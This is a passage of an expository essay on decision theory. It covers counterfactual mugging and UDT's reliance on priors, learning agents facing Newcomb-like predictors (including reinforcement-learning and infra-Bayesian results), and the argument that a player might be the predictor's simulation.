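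This is the best of the replies, but it assumes that Nomega's prize stays at $10,000. A few more symbols can describe a prize of 10⁴⁰ dollars, so prizes can easily grow faster than the penalty for complexity. The same problem arises in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance he is telling the truth seems to justify handing it over. The usual defences are to limit how much any outcome can matter or to believe large promises less, and a follower of UDT needs one of them even if no mugger ever appears.

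### How much depends on the prior?

An opposite predictor can also be described without mentioning Omega. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards admire agents who update on what they observe, and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update everywhere else. If the reward is large enough, UDT recommends refusing to pay Omega on Earth. The lizards' rule is general, so the extra complexity of referring to Omega doesn't count against them.

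Lizard World can be very improbable and still affect whether you should pay, because Omega is improbable too. Suppose Omega's prior probability is one in a billion, and the lizards' reward is worth $1 million. Refusing is then the better policy if Lizard World's prior probability is above about 1 in 200 billion. In general, the less probable your prior made the problem you face, the more easily another improbable scenario can change which policy is best.

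EDT and CDT are less exposed to this problem because their agents update on what they observe. Such an agent can also start with strange beliefs, for instance that a god who never intervenes will reward her after death for not eating apples. But that hypothesis implies something about what she should expect to see, so her observations can make it less probable. Once she is sure that she lives on Earth, she has no reason to care what lizards would have paid her elsewhere. UDT uses only the prior probability of Lizard World, which no observation can lower.

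UDT therefore recommends paying provided the prior contains nothing that outweighs Omega's offer. Demski regards this as a large assumption, because an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will contain many strange worlds. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026) similarly describes UDT as working well in well-defined problems with a high prior probability but in some senses not learning. In this respect UDT is far more sensitive to its prior than EDT or CDT. Two followers of UDT who have seen the same evidence and now agree about everything in the actual world can still disagree about paying because they started from different priors.

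### Which knowledge should you set aside?

The calculation that gave $4,950 assumed that Omega exists and has made its offer, but not that you lost the toss. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* poses a dilemma about this. If the agent may take account of having met Omega, it is unclear why she may not also take account of how the coin landed. If she may not take account of the meeting, then only her original prior matters, and that prior also includes Nomegas and lizards.

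Most people first work out the problem by setting aside only their knowledge of the toss, which makes the problem tractable. But you learn about the game and your loss in the same conversation, so you never know about the game without knowing that you lost. To reason as if you knew about Omega but not the toss, you have to construct a state of mind you were never in. You could also construct one in which you forget Omega as well, and the recommendation to pay may disappear. If you construct one in which you remember the toss, the recommendation does disappear.

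A further difficulty is that your estimate of a probability can change over time, so whether you should pay may depend on which estimate you use. A fair coin hides this, since everybody gives it a probability of one half until it lands. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) replaces the coin with an urn that contains a red or a blue marble. If the marble is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units of utility, provided you would have paid had it been blue. If it is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units. A policy of paying is worth adopting if the probability of red is above one half. But you have studied the urn for years, and your estimate has gone up and down. Other people have run a prediction market on the colour, and Omega shows you a chart of its prices. If your estimate for red was 55% ten years ago and 45% last week, the older estimate favours paying and the newer one favours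 refusing. With Nesov's stakes, any estimate above 1% favours paying, so the date would seldom matter.

People who become convinced of UDT as adults face this question about everything they know. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes one possible reason for such a person to adopt a policy of paying. By her current beliefs, committing to pay raises her expected winnings in muggings she may face later. This makes what she knows today a natural starting point. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) questions whether it is natural enough. Suppose you resolve that if you ever become updateless, you will use today's prior. You could later reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the idea, and that only historical accident prevented it. You could then adopt your fifteen-year-old self's prior instead,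 and there is no obvious place to stop going back.

An early prior may also omit possibilities. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, and few people's earlier selves had considered Omega. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way to deal with such gaps. In its example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. The two drivers head for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Alice loses 10 in a crash and 1 if she swerves after the predictor keeps going. If she is committed to keep going whatever happens, a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve, so she will lose nothing, but a crazy predictor will keep going regardless. If c is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, she loses 10c on average with the commitment, compared with 1 if she is prepared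 to swerve, so she should be prepared to swerve if c is above 1/10.

When c is 5%, UDT recommends that she keep going. If she then sees the predictor keep going too, she knows it is crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. UDT still recommends that she keep going and crash.

Now suppose that crazy predictors had never occurred to her, and she thinks of them only when the car keeps coming. If she is what Macé and colleagues call closed-minded, she sticks to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the outset, and swerves if the answer is above 1/10. Being open-minded makes her easier to exploit, because a normal predictor who foresees that she will reconsider can keep going to make her do so, and she will lose 1 where a closed-minded driver would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues accept this drawback because they think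 it is worse to follow a plan that ignores important possibilities.

Someone who first hears of Nomega after deciding to pay Omega is in a similar position. If she is open-minded, she asks whether she should have given Nomega more than 33% of their combined prior probability. It doesn't matter that she has met Omega and not Nomega, because she is correcting her prior rather than updating it. The proposal specifies when she should reconsider, but she still needs a principle for setting the new prior, which Macé and colleagues don't provide.

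Demski goes further and argues that an agent should sometimes really update. Suppose Omega asks you for another $100 every week over the same lost toss, and would have given you $10,000 every week if you had won. UDT recommends paying for ever, but by the hundredth week you may feel that you are wasting money for the sake of a world that never existed. Demski considers a requirement that agents eventually update on each fact they learn, though perhaps slowly. An agent who meets this requirement will eventually stop obeying imaginary lizards and stop paying for the old toss.

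A defender of UDT can answer that the agent ignores a fact only when her prior gives her a good reason to. Demski replies that the reason is good only if the prior is, and she may doubt that it is. He imagines designers who have narrowed down the correct prior for an AI to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would surely want the AI to find out which is correct and act on the answer, not to keep giving both equal weight. People who are unsure what their own prior should be have the same reason to learn.

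Demski also sketches a compromise modelled on bargaining between possible worlds. Suppose you have $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times over a single coin toss. If you choose the policy that maximises the product of your final wealth if you win and your final wealth if you lose, you pay twice and then refuse. You end up with $20,500 if you win and $300 if you lose, whereas paying all five times would leave you with nothing after a loss. Demski calls the analysis a toy. He thinks some condition must separate the facts an agent should update on from those it should set aside, but he hasn't found it.

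## Can an agent that learns only from experience reach these verdicts?

So far the agent has known the payoff table and the predictor's rule, and has estimated the predictor's accuracy from what happened to other people. In this section she faces the two boxes repeatedly and records only which option she took and how much money she left with. She doesn't need to know that a predictor exists. Whether she ends up taking one box depends on how she learns from this record and on whether the predictor can foresee her experiments.

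### Averaging the rewards of each act

An agent can average the winnings from each act and usually take the act with the higher average. If the predictor forecasts each choice separately, the average for one-boxing approaches R1·M and the average for two-boxing approaches K + (1 − R2)M. These are the values EDT assigns to the two acts, so the agent learns to take one box whenever EDT recommends it. She doesn't need a prior over accuracies or a view about what causes the box to be full.

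The agent has to keep trying both acts. If she tries each once and then always takes the one with the higher average payoff, she can get stuck two-boxing. With a 99% accurate predictor, there is a 1% chance that her first attempt at one-boxing pays nothing. If that happens, she will never one-box again, because two-boxing always pays at least $1,000. With a 60% accurate predictor, at least 40% of such agents would get stuck. Learning algorithms avoid this problem by exploring, or occasionally choosing an act at random.

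An agent that averages its results by act also reaches EDT's verdicts in cases where they cost it money. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* analyses one such case, XOR blackmail. Your house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost you $1 million. A predictor who knows whether you have termites sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if either you have termites or you would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Among people who get the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1 million, so an agent that averages the results of each response learns to pay. But payers get the letter 99% of the time and refusers only 1%. Over all rounds, including those without a letter, payers lose $10,990 on average and refusers lose $10,000.

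### Can the predictor foresee your experiments?

An agent who explores lets a random number make some of her choices. A predictor who knows her habits perfectly might still be unable to foresee that number. Suppose she takes one box 95% of the time, and the predictor fills the box in 95% of rounds, regardless of what she does in each. One-boxing then averages $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000, so she starts taking both boxes more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often, but two-boxing still averages $1,000 more. She ends up taking both boxes almost every time and averaging little more than $1,000 a round.

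The same learning method therefore leads to EDT's choice with one predictor and to CDT's with the other. Random exploration works like a randomised experiment. If the predictor can't foresee the agent's random acts, she correctly learns that taking both boxes doesn't empty the opaque one. If it can foresee them, the contents follow her choices even when she chooses by coin flip, and she learns to act as if she controlled the box. In the intermediate case, where the predictor foresees a share m of her choices, including random ones, and otherwise predicts from her habits, one-boxing has the higher average payoff when m is above K/M, which is also EDT's threshold.

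In XOR blackmail, an agent does better if the predictor can't foresee her experiments. If she usually pays, she will sometimes refuse at random after getting the letter. The predictor expected her to pay, and in that case it sends the letter only if she has no termites, so refusing costs her nothing. She therefore learns to refuse, which is the better policy.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a trial in which a self-driving car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and the trial favours careful driving. Once many cars that drive carefully are on the road, people learn that they are careful and start cutting in front of them. The trial missed this because it measured only the effect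 of driving carefully for a day.

### Choosing now to shape later forecasts

A predictor that learns from your earlier choices gives you a different reason to take one box, and that reason appeared on Mackie's list. If the predictor always expects you to repeat your last choice, taking one box today costs you $1,000 but puts $1 million in tomorrow's box. Because today's choice causes tomorrow's million, CDT recommends one-boxing in every round but the last, provided you value a dollar tomorrow at more than a tenth of a cent today.

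An agent who averages each round's winnings separately for one-boxing and two-boxing learns to two-box. The box's contents today depend on her choice yesterday, so as long as her habits are steady, the box is full equally often whichever act she takes today, and two-boxing averages $1,000 more. To discover the benefit of one-boxing, she would also have to record her previous choice and give each act some credit for the next round's winnings.

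This predictor can look flawless, because someone who always makes the same choice will never see it err. In the coin test, however, it will be right only half the time. If a predictor keeps succeeding in that test and an agent who cares only about the current round still takes one box, she isn't doing so to build a reputation.

### Which policies can a learner settle on?

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent chooses an act, and the current state and the act determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process by letting these probabilities also depend on the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each act in each state. If the predictor forecasts the act itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise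 unpredictably, an ordinary Markov decision process is enough to model the problem. Bell and colleagues consider a predictor of policies more realistic for AI systems, because someone with the source code may know the probability of each act without knowing which one the agent will choose.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the large prize is 10 and the small one 5. An agent who takes one box with probability p finds the opaque box full with probability p, whichever act she then takes:

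| p | Average when she takes one box | Average when she takes both | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The overall average is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is always to take one box. But two-boxing averages 5 more than one-boxing in every row.

Bell and colleagues prove that this difference determines which policies a learner can settle on. Their theorem covers value-based learners, which estimate the future reward from each act in each state and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates for that policy become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is at least as good as any alternative, given the policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually estimate a higher reward for a better act and move towards it. Always taking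 both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in the table, so a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on the best policy.

An agent that learns only from experience can settle on one-boxing if it stops exploring early enough. The theorem then requires only that the acts it continues to take be equally good, and an agent that always takes one box meets this condition trivially. It earns 10 a round because it never finds out that an occasional unforeseen act would have earned 15.

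Sometimes a learner can't settle on a policy. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus problem, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects you to be. Bell and colleagues give surviving a value of 10 and let Death choose each city with the same probability as you. Choosing each city half the time is then the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that nearly always takes the act with the higher estimated value can't do this. Whenever it favours one city, Death goes there more often, and the other city starts to look better.

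A learner that chooses more evenly when its estimates are close does better. In simulations of a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5, such learners reliably reached the ratifiable policy of choosing Aleppo two times in three, provided their randomness faded slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem, with three acts, on which these learners fail. Its only ratifiable policy is to take each act a third of the time, and a learner that comes close to this mixture moves away again. They prove that the learner almost surely never converges, although they also prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to changes in policy.

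These results concern learners that assign values to acts. An agent could instead try out whole policies, for example by taking one box for 1,000 rounds and then both boxes for 1,000 rounds, and compare the average payoffs. With the payoffs in the table, she would average 10 from one-boxing and 5 from two-boxing, so she would return to one-boxing. Bell and colleagues report that earlier work on learners of this kind usually shows them converging to the policy with the highest expected utility as EDT calculates it.

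### Learning by testing promises

A different approach judges advice by results. In Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, the agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an act in every round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also states how much she expects to get. The theory counts her as rational if she meets two requirements:

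- In the long run, her estimates are on average no higher than her actual rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she tests it again and again by following its recommendation. She may go on rejecting it only if its total shortfall in these tests grows without limit.

Suppose the predictor is always right, even when the agent is testing a hypothesis. Whenever she tests "take one box and get $1,000,000", she gets the million, so she can reject that hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, she must expect at least a million each round. Since her estimates can't stay too high, her average winnings must also reach a million, which requires one-boxing in nearly every round. When she tests "take both boxes and get $1,001,000", she gets only $1,000, so she may ignore that hypothesis. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and she can't tell in advance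 when it will err, a similar theorem guarantees her an average of at least $990,000, and she again learns to take one box.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer program could meet the requirements by running an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises for the right to choose the act, but can't bid more money than it has. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses its money, but a small, shrinking allowance lets it try again occasionally.

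The agent learns to one-box without estimating the predictor's accuracy, and she isn't trying to influence later rounds, because the theory considers only the current reward. But the theorems describe only the long run and imply nothing about what she should do in her first thousand games. They also depend on the predictor foreseeing when she will test two-boxing. If it based its predictions only on her habits, then while she mostly took one box, every test would pay the promised $1,001,000, and she couldn't go on ignoring that promise.

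### Planning for the worst case

A Bayesian learner has another difficulty with predictors. The usual guarantees that she will learn the truth assume that one of her hypotheses describes the world exactly. A world with a good predictor in it contains a model of her, including all her hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent has to be more complex than any hypothesis it works with, so it is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

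Infra-Bayesianism therefore allows hypotheses that describe the world only in part. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the members of the set. The agent values each policy by its expected result under the least favourable member and picks the policy with the highest value:

value(policy) = minimum, over all P in the set, of the expected reward under P

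She can still assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses of this kind and average over them. If every set has just one member, she is an ordinary Bayesian.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gets a worst-case planner to take one box by treating a wrong forecast by a perfect predictor as a contradiction. Without this rule, the worst case for a one-boxer would be an empty box, which seems to favour two-boxing. The model includes the possibility that the predictor expected two-boxing, but if the agent then takes one box, that possibility disappears and counts as no loss. The worst remaining case is a full box for a one-boxer and an empty box for a two-boxer, so one-boxing is the better choice. A learner with this model among its hypotheses has to converge to one-boxing in repeated play to keep its losses low.

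In a discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, a reader objects that infra-Bayesianism looks like EDT with zero credence in a wrong forecast. The reply is that the comparison is right for Newcomb's problem, but that the two theories differ in counterfactual mugging. After an observation, an infra-Bayesian agent still counts the value of the outcomes she has ruled out, so she follows the plan that looked best beforehand. She pays Omega, as a follower of UDT would, and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. The objection is still fair for Newcomb's problem, where the verdict depends mostly on the assumption that forecasts match choices.

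The agent's decision also depends heavily on which possibilities she leaves without probabilities. Suppose she puts an honest predictor and a fraud who always leaves the opaque box empty in the same set. In the worst case, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,000, so she takes both boxes, however far-fetched she considers the fraud. EDT would recommend one box even if she thought fraud was 99% likely. If the honest predictor never errs, taking both boxes won't show her which predictor she faces, because the opaque box will be empty either way.

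### Experiments with worst-case learners

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind for simple one-state problems. As a check, they gave an agent hypotheses with only one member each, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four games with two slot-machine arms.

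In a second game, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process resets both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4 a round. At worst it falls 0.3 a round behind the better arm, while an agent that always picked the first could fall 0.5 behind. The Bayesian agents it was compared with were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, so the experiment shows only that some priors do badly.

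Aryal and colleagues' Newcomb experiment uses prizes of M = 10 and K = 1. Their infra-Bayesian agent switches from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy passes 0.55, the usual threshold of 1/2 + K/(2M). The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, not the act that follows, so a learner that compared the average payoffs of the two acts would end up taking both boxes. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by comparing policies. But it was given the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn about the predictor.

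The agents did have to learn in the last experiment. They chose between two arms without knowing which was better. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The two baselines were Bayesian agents that started with a probability that the world was risky. The greedy one took the arm with the higher expected reward, while the other used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky and planned for the worse case. Regret is the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

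| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
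| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. It did far better than one with a badly wrong prior, but when nearly all worlds were safe, its caution led to about 100 times as much regret. A median regret of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times, at 0.4 each time. An agent unsure whether a predictor is honest would face the same trade-off, but none of the experiments tested that.

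### Situations that a policy never reaches

Even an infra-Bayesian learner fails on some predictor problems. Kosoy's theory requires a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, a problem violates this condition if a bad policy differs from the best policy only in situations that never arise under the bad policy. An agent following the bad policy would then see nothing that distinguishes that policy from the best one.

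The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor and the standard rule, violates this condition. Someone who would take both boxes if she saw the million always finds that box empty and takes the $1,000. The best policy is also to take both boxes when the million is missing, so it differs from hers only when the box is full. Her experience doesn't rule out that the box would always be empty even if she were disposed to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. In the worst case, then, a policy of one-boxing on seeing a full box gains her nothing. An infra-Bayesian learner comes to expect an empty box and is indifferent about what to do with a full one.

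Occasional errors by the predictor can fix this. Suppose the predictor fills the box with probability ε for people who would take both boxes. If it keeps treating the agent as a two-boxer, she will eventually see a full box, and she contradicts the forecast by taking only that box. With ε at 1%, the chance that she hasn't yet seen a full box is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. The worst case in which the predictor always expects her to take both boxes therefore loses weight over the rounds. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that, over enough rounds, leaving the $1,000 becomes the optimal policy for the learner.

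The predictor must sometimes fill the box for two-boxers. If its only error is to leave the box empty for some one-boxers, a two-boxer still never sees the million, and the condition still fails. The learner must also evaluate policies rather than single acts. An agent that averages its winnings from each act over the cases where it saw a full box will learn to take both boxes, as EDT recommends, however often the predictor errs.

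An agent who experiments with whole policies can learn without any errors. If she sincerely resolves to leave the $1,000 whenever the other box is full, and the predictor reads her resolution, full boxes will start to appear. She then has to attribute the change to her resolution, because she acted the same way with empty boxes before and after it.

Counterfactual mugging satisfies pseudocausality, since someone who would refuse is still asked for the $100 half the time. An infra-Bayesian agent can therefore learn to pay when the game is repeated, while an agent who considers only the choice she faces after losing the toss learns to refuse.

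### Learning as a follower of EDT or CDT

A follower of either theory can also learn about the predictor as she goes along. In the sequential versions of EDT and CDT by Everitt and colleagues, an agent receives a model of the world with a hidden state in it, which can affect both what she observes and what she does. The predictor's accuracy could be part of this hidden state. Let s be the hidden state and h the history of her acts and observations so far. The theories differ in the probability they use for s when she evaluates her next act:

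- CDT uses P(s | h).
- Action-evidential theory uses P(s | h, next act).
- Policy-evidential theory uses P(s | h, next act and all planned later acts).

All three treat past acts as evidence, so after a thousand rounds, followers of EDT and CDT with the same model and history can agree that the predictor is right 99% of the time. They still disagree about what to do in the next round.

EDT has two versions here because an evidentialist can treat her plans, as well as her actions, as evidence. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a parasite makes people want to pet cats, and a doctor can test for it and remove it for a fee. The agent may later meet a kitten, which she plans not to pet. Under the policy-evidential theory, this plan is already evidence that she is healthy, so she skips the doctor, but under the action-evidential theory, she has no such evidence until she meets the kitten,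 so she pays for the visit. A policy-evidential agent who plans to one-box for years could likewise take that plan as evidence about today's box.

CDT's recommendation also depends on how the agent models the problem, and she may not be able to determine the right model from her history of acts and rewards. One model has a hidden state, "full" or "empty", that is correlated with her choice, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. Another has no hidden state, only a 99% chance of the million after one-boxing and a 1% chance after two-boxing. CDT then recommends one box, because in this model the act affects the chance of getting the million. Both models assign the same probabilities to every sequence of acts and rewards, so EDT recommends one box with either. Everitt and colleagues regard it as an open question how to divide uncertainty between hidden states and chance. An agent who knows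 that the predictor sealed the box before she chose has a reason to prefer the first model, but she didn't learn that from her winnings.

### What no experience can teach

Each round shows the agent only what followed the act she took, not what would have followed the other act. Opening the opaque box afterwards doesn't help, because one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to hold its contents fixed when imagining the other choice. She can learn from more rounds how often two-boxers find the million, but not whether to hold the contents fixed.

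Some standards for judging learners depend on whether one-boxing or two-boxing is correct. A common one compares an agent's winnings with what she would have got by always choosing some other act. If the comparison holds the contents of each box fixed, someone who always takes one box falls $1,000 short in every round, and someone who always takes both never falls short. By this measure two-boxers learn perfectly, although against a 99% accurate predictor they earn on average $979,000 less per round than one-boxers.

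Oesterheld and colleagues avoid such standards by leaving the rewards of untaken acts undefined. To show why, they describe an agent offered two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and nothing otherwise. An agent who always takes the first option could say each time that the second would have paid twice as much, but she can never collect the 1, because if she takes the second option, her program hasn't chosen the first. Their theory requires her to learn to take the first option. A causal decision theorist can reply that they assumed what they needed to prove by counting only the rewards that agents obtain.

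The agent also learns only about the kind of choice she experiments with. If she explores by tossing a coin, she learns what happens when she chooses at random, and a predictor may treat such choices differently. Nozick's predictor, for instance, leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, so an agent who tried one-boxing only at random would conclude that it never pays. To learn what happens when she deliberately takes one box, she has to do so in a round where the predictor could have foreseen it.

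## What if you may be the predictor's simulation of you?

The calculations so far assume that you are the person facing the real boxes. A predictor that is almost never wrong puts this in doubt, because it might predict your choice by running a simulation detailed enough to think your thoughts. The simulation would also believe it was facing two boxes, so you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation or the person. If you are the simulation, your choice determines whether the predictor fills the real box. Because you might be, CDT may recommend taking only one box, even though your choice can't affect the past.

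### The argument

Neal proposed that you may be the predictor's simulation in a 1980s paper that the journal *Mind* rejected, and first published the idea in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought of it independently and described it in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* (2005). Both ask how anyone could predict choices almost perfectly when a choice can depend on very small things. In Neal's examples, an old memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks mid-calculation. Aaronson imagines a player who remembers a summer camp counsellor telling him off for hiding candy bars. The player counts the letters in the names that came to mind and takes one box because the total, 27, is odd. A predictor that can foresee this can foresee almost anything about him. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete" and concludes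 that the predictor must be running a copy of you.

According to functionalism, anything that works in the right way is a mind, whatever it is made of. If that is true, the copy is conscious. It has your memories and seems to itself to be in the same room. Pinching yourself can't show whether you are the copy, because the copy does that too.

David Lewis came close to this argument in 1979, when he wrote that the best way to predict whether he would take the thousand would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that several writers mentioned such simulations without noticing that the reader might be one.

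### What one-boxing is worth

Suppose you know that the predictor runs one simulation, and that the simulation wants the original to get the money. The original's winnings then depend on which of the two you are and on what the other one does:

| | You are the original, simulation takes one | You are the original, simulation takes both | You are the simulation, original takes one | You are the simulation, original takes both |
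|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is no longer better in every column, so CDT needs probabilities. At even odds of being the simulation, one-boxing gains

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

whatever the predictor's accuracy. EDT also treats your choice as evidence that the other one of you chooses the same way, with probability R. The gain is then

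(M − K)R = $999,000 × R

When R is close to 1, this is about twice CDT's figure, because CDT counts the effect of only one choice. Two of you are choosing, and if both take one box, the total gain is 2 × $499,500. When R = 0.5, your choice carries no information about the other's, so the two figures are equal.

Neal uses this result to defend CDT. Many people feel sure that they should take one box against a nearly perfect predictor, and evidentialists count that feeling in their favour. If such a predictor has to simulate people, CDT also recommends taking one box. Neal still recommends taking both boxes against a predictor that only sorts people into groups. He grants that someone may refuse to call the simulation case a Newcomb problem, because the player doesn't know that she is the original, but says that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible.

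### How likely must it be that you are the simulation?

CDT needs much less than even odds. Let c be your credence that you are the simulation. CDT recommends one box when

cM > (1 − c)K, that is, when c > K/(M + K)

With the standard prizes the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

Neal sets aside the case of a player who only suspects that the predictor simulates people, but an agent who is learning about the predictor will be in that position. Let s be her credence that it runs one simulation of her, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box are unrelated to her choice. To derive c from s, she needs a rule for self-locating belief, and philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

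Their usual test case is Sleeping Beauty. A fair coin decides whether experimenters wake a woman once or twice, and they erase her memory of the first waking. Halfers think that on waking she should give each result of the toss a probability of one half. Thirders think she should give the result with one waking a probability of one third, because on average only one waking in three follows that result. Similarly, a predictor that simulates you puts two people in your position instead of one. Halfing therefore gives c = s/2, and thirding gives c = s/(1 + s). *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes a predictor that simulates you only if a coin lands tails and otherwise fills the box at random. This predictor is 75% accurate, and your credence in being the simulation should be 1/4 by halfing or 1/3 by thirding.

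A worked example gives the value of s above which each theory recommends taking one box. If the predictor simulates a follower of EDT, she expects the other copy to choose as she does, so she gains M − K by taking one box instead of two. If the predictor doesn't simulate her, she loses K by taking only one.

| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2K/(M + K), about 0.002 | K/M, or 0.001 |
| EDT | K/M, or 0.001 | K/(2M − K), about 0.0005 |

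UDT needs no such rule, because it compares policies by the prior, and it switches at K/M. CDT agrees with UDT exactly when combined with thirding, and EDT does when combined with halfing. An EDT thirder counts the million twice, because she gives extra weight to the world with two copies and then credits her choice with what both copies do. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, studies the same two combinations, using a refined version of halfing with EDT.

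A halfer who starts with s = 1/2 and then learns for certain that she is the original must, by Bayes' rule, lower s to 1/3. This is awkward because that fact seems irrelevant to how the predictor works. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson illustrates the difficulty with a coin toss that produces either a thousand copies of you or none. You wake in a white room, and many people would say that the odds are still 50/50. In a variant, 999 of the thousand copies wake in blue rooms instead. Anyone who says 50/50 before seeing the colour must, on seeing white, be almost certain that nobody copied her. Many people find that as hard to accept as the thirders' odds of 1,000 to 1 in the original case. With the standard prizes, the disagreement between halfers and thirders affects CDT's choice only when s is between 0.001 and 0.002.

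### Can you learn that the predictor simulates people?

A very good record raises s, much as it raised your credence in a trapdoor. Suppose you start with a credence of one in a million that the predictor simulates people with 99.99% accuracy, and otherwise you think it sorts them into groups and is right 90% of the time. CDT again switches to one box after 66 straight successes if you are a thirder, or 73 if you are a halfer. One failure would cancel about 66 successes. If you instead have no idea how accurate sorting can be and spread your credence evenly over every accuracy, a thirder needs about 1,100 successes before CDT switches.

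The same successes are also evidence that the predictor cheats. One commenter on *Dude, it's like you read my mind* thought cheating the simpler explanation, since a conjuror who changes the contents afterwards doesn't need to know anything about your mind. Which explanation is right makes little difference to CDT, because a thirder takes one box when s + t is above K/M, where t is your credence in such a trick. But if you think it likely enough that the successes were staged, no number of them will make CDT recommend one box, just as with the trapdoor.

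Aaronson's letter-counting player suggests a better test than a longer record. Some players could choose by the number of letters in whatever name comes to mind, and others by a coin that a friend tosses outside the room after the prediction:

| How the predictor works | Ordinary choices | Choices by letter count | Choices by outside coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts people into groups | Often right | Right half the time | Right half the time |
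| Simulates people | Nearly always right | Nearly always right | Right half the time |
| Changes the box afterwards | Always right | Always right | Always right |

The coin has to be outside the room because a thorough simulation would include the room, and perhaps any coin tossed in it. A low hit rate wouldn't rule out simulation either, because, as Neal points out, a careless assistant might sometimes fill the wrong box even if the simulation is excellent.

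### Does accurate prediction need a simulation?

A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, so it may need only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could make that choice depend on any part you liked. But few people do, and if 999 players in 1,000 decide for ordinary reasons that show up in a questionnaire, a predictor can be 99.9% accurate without simulating anyone. The same commenter suggested that the argument could undermine itself. If the argument became famous and everyone accepted it, the predictor would only have to check whether you had heard of it. The predictor would then fill nearly every box, so you should take both boxes.

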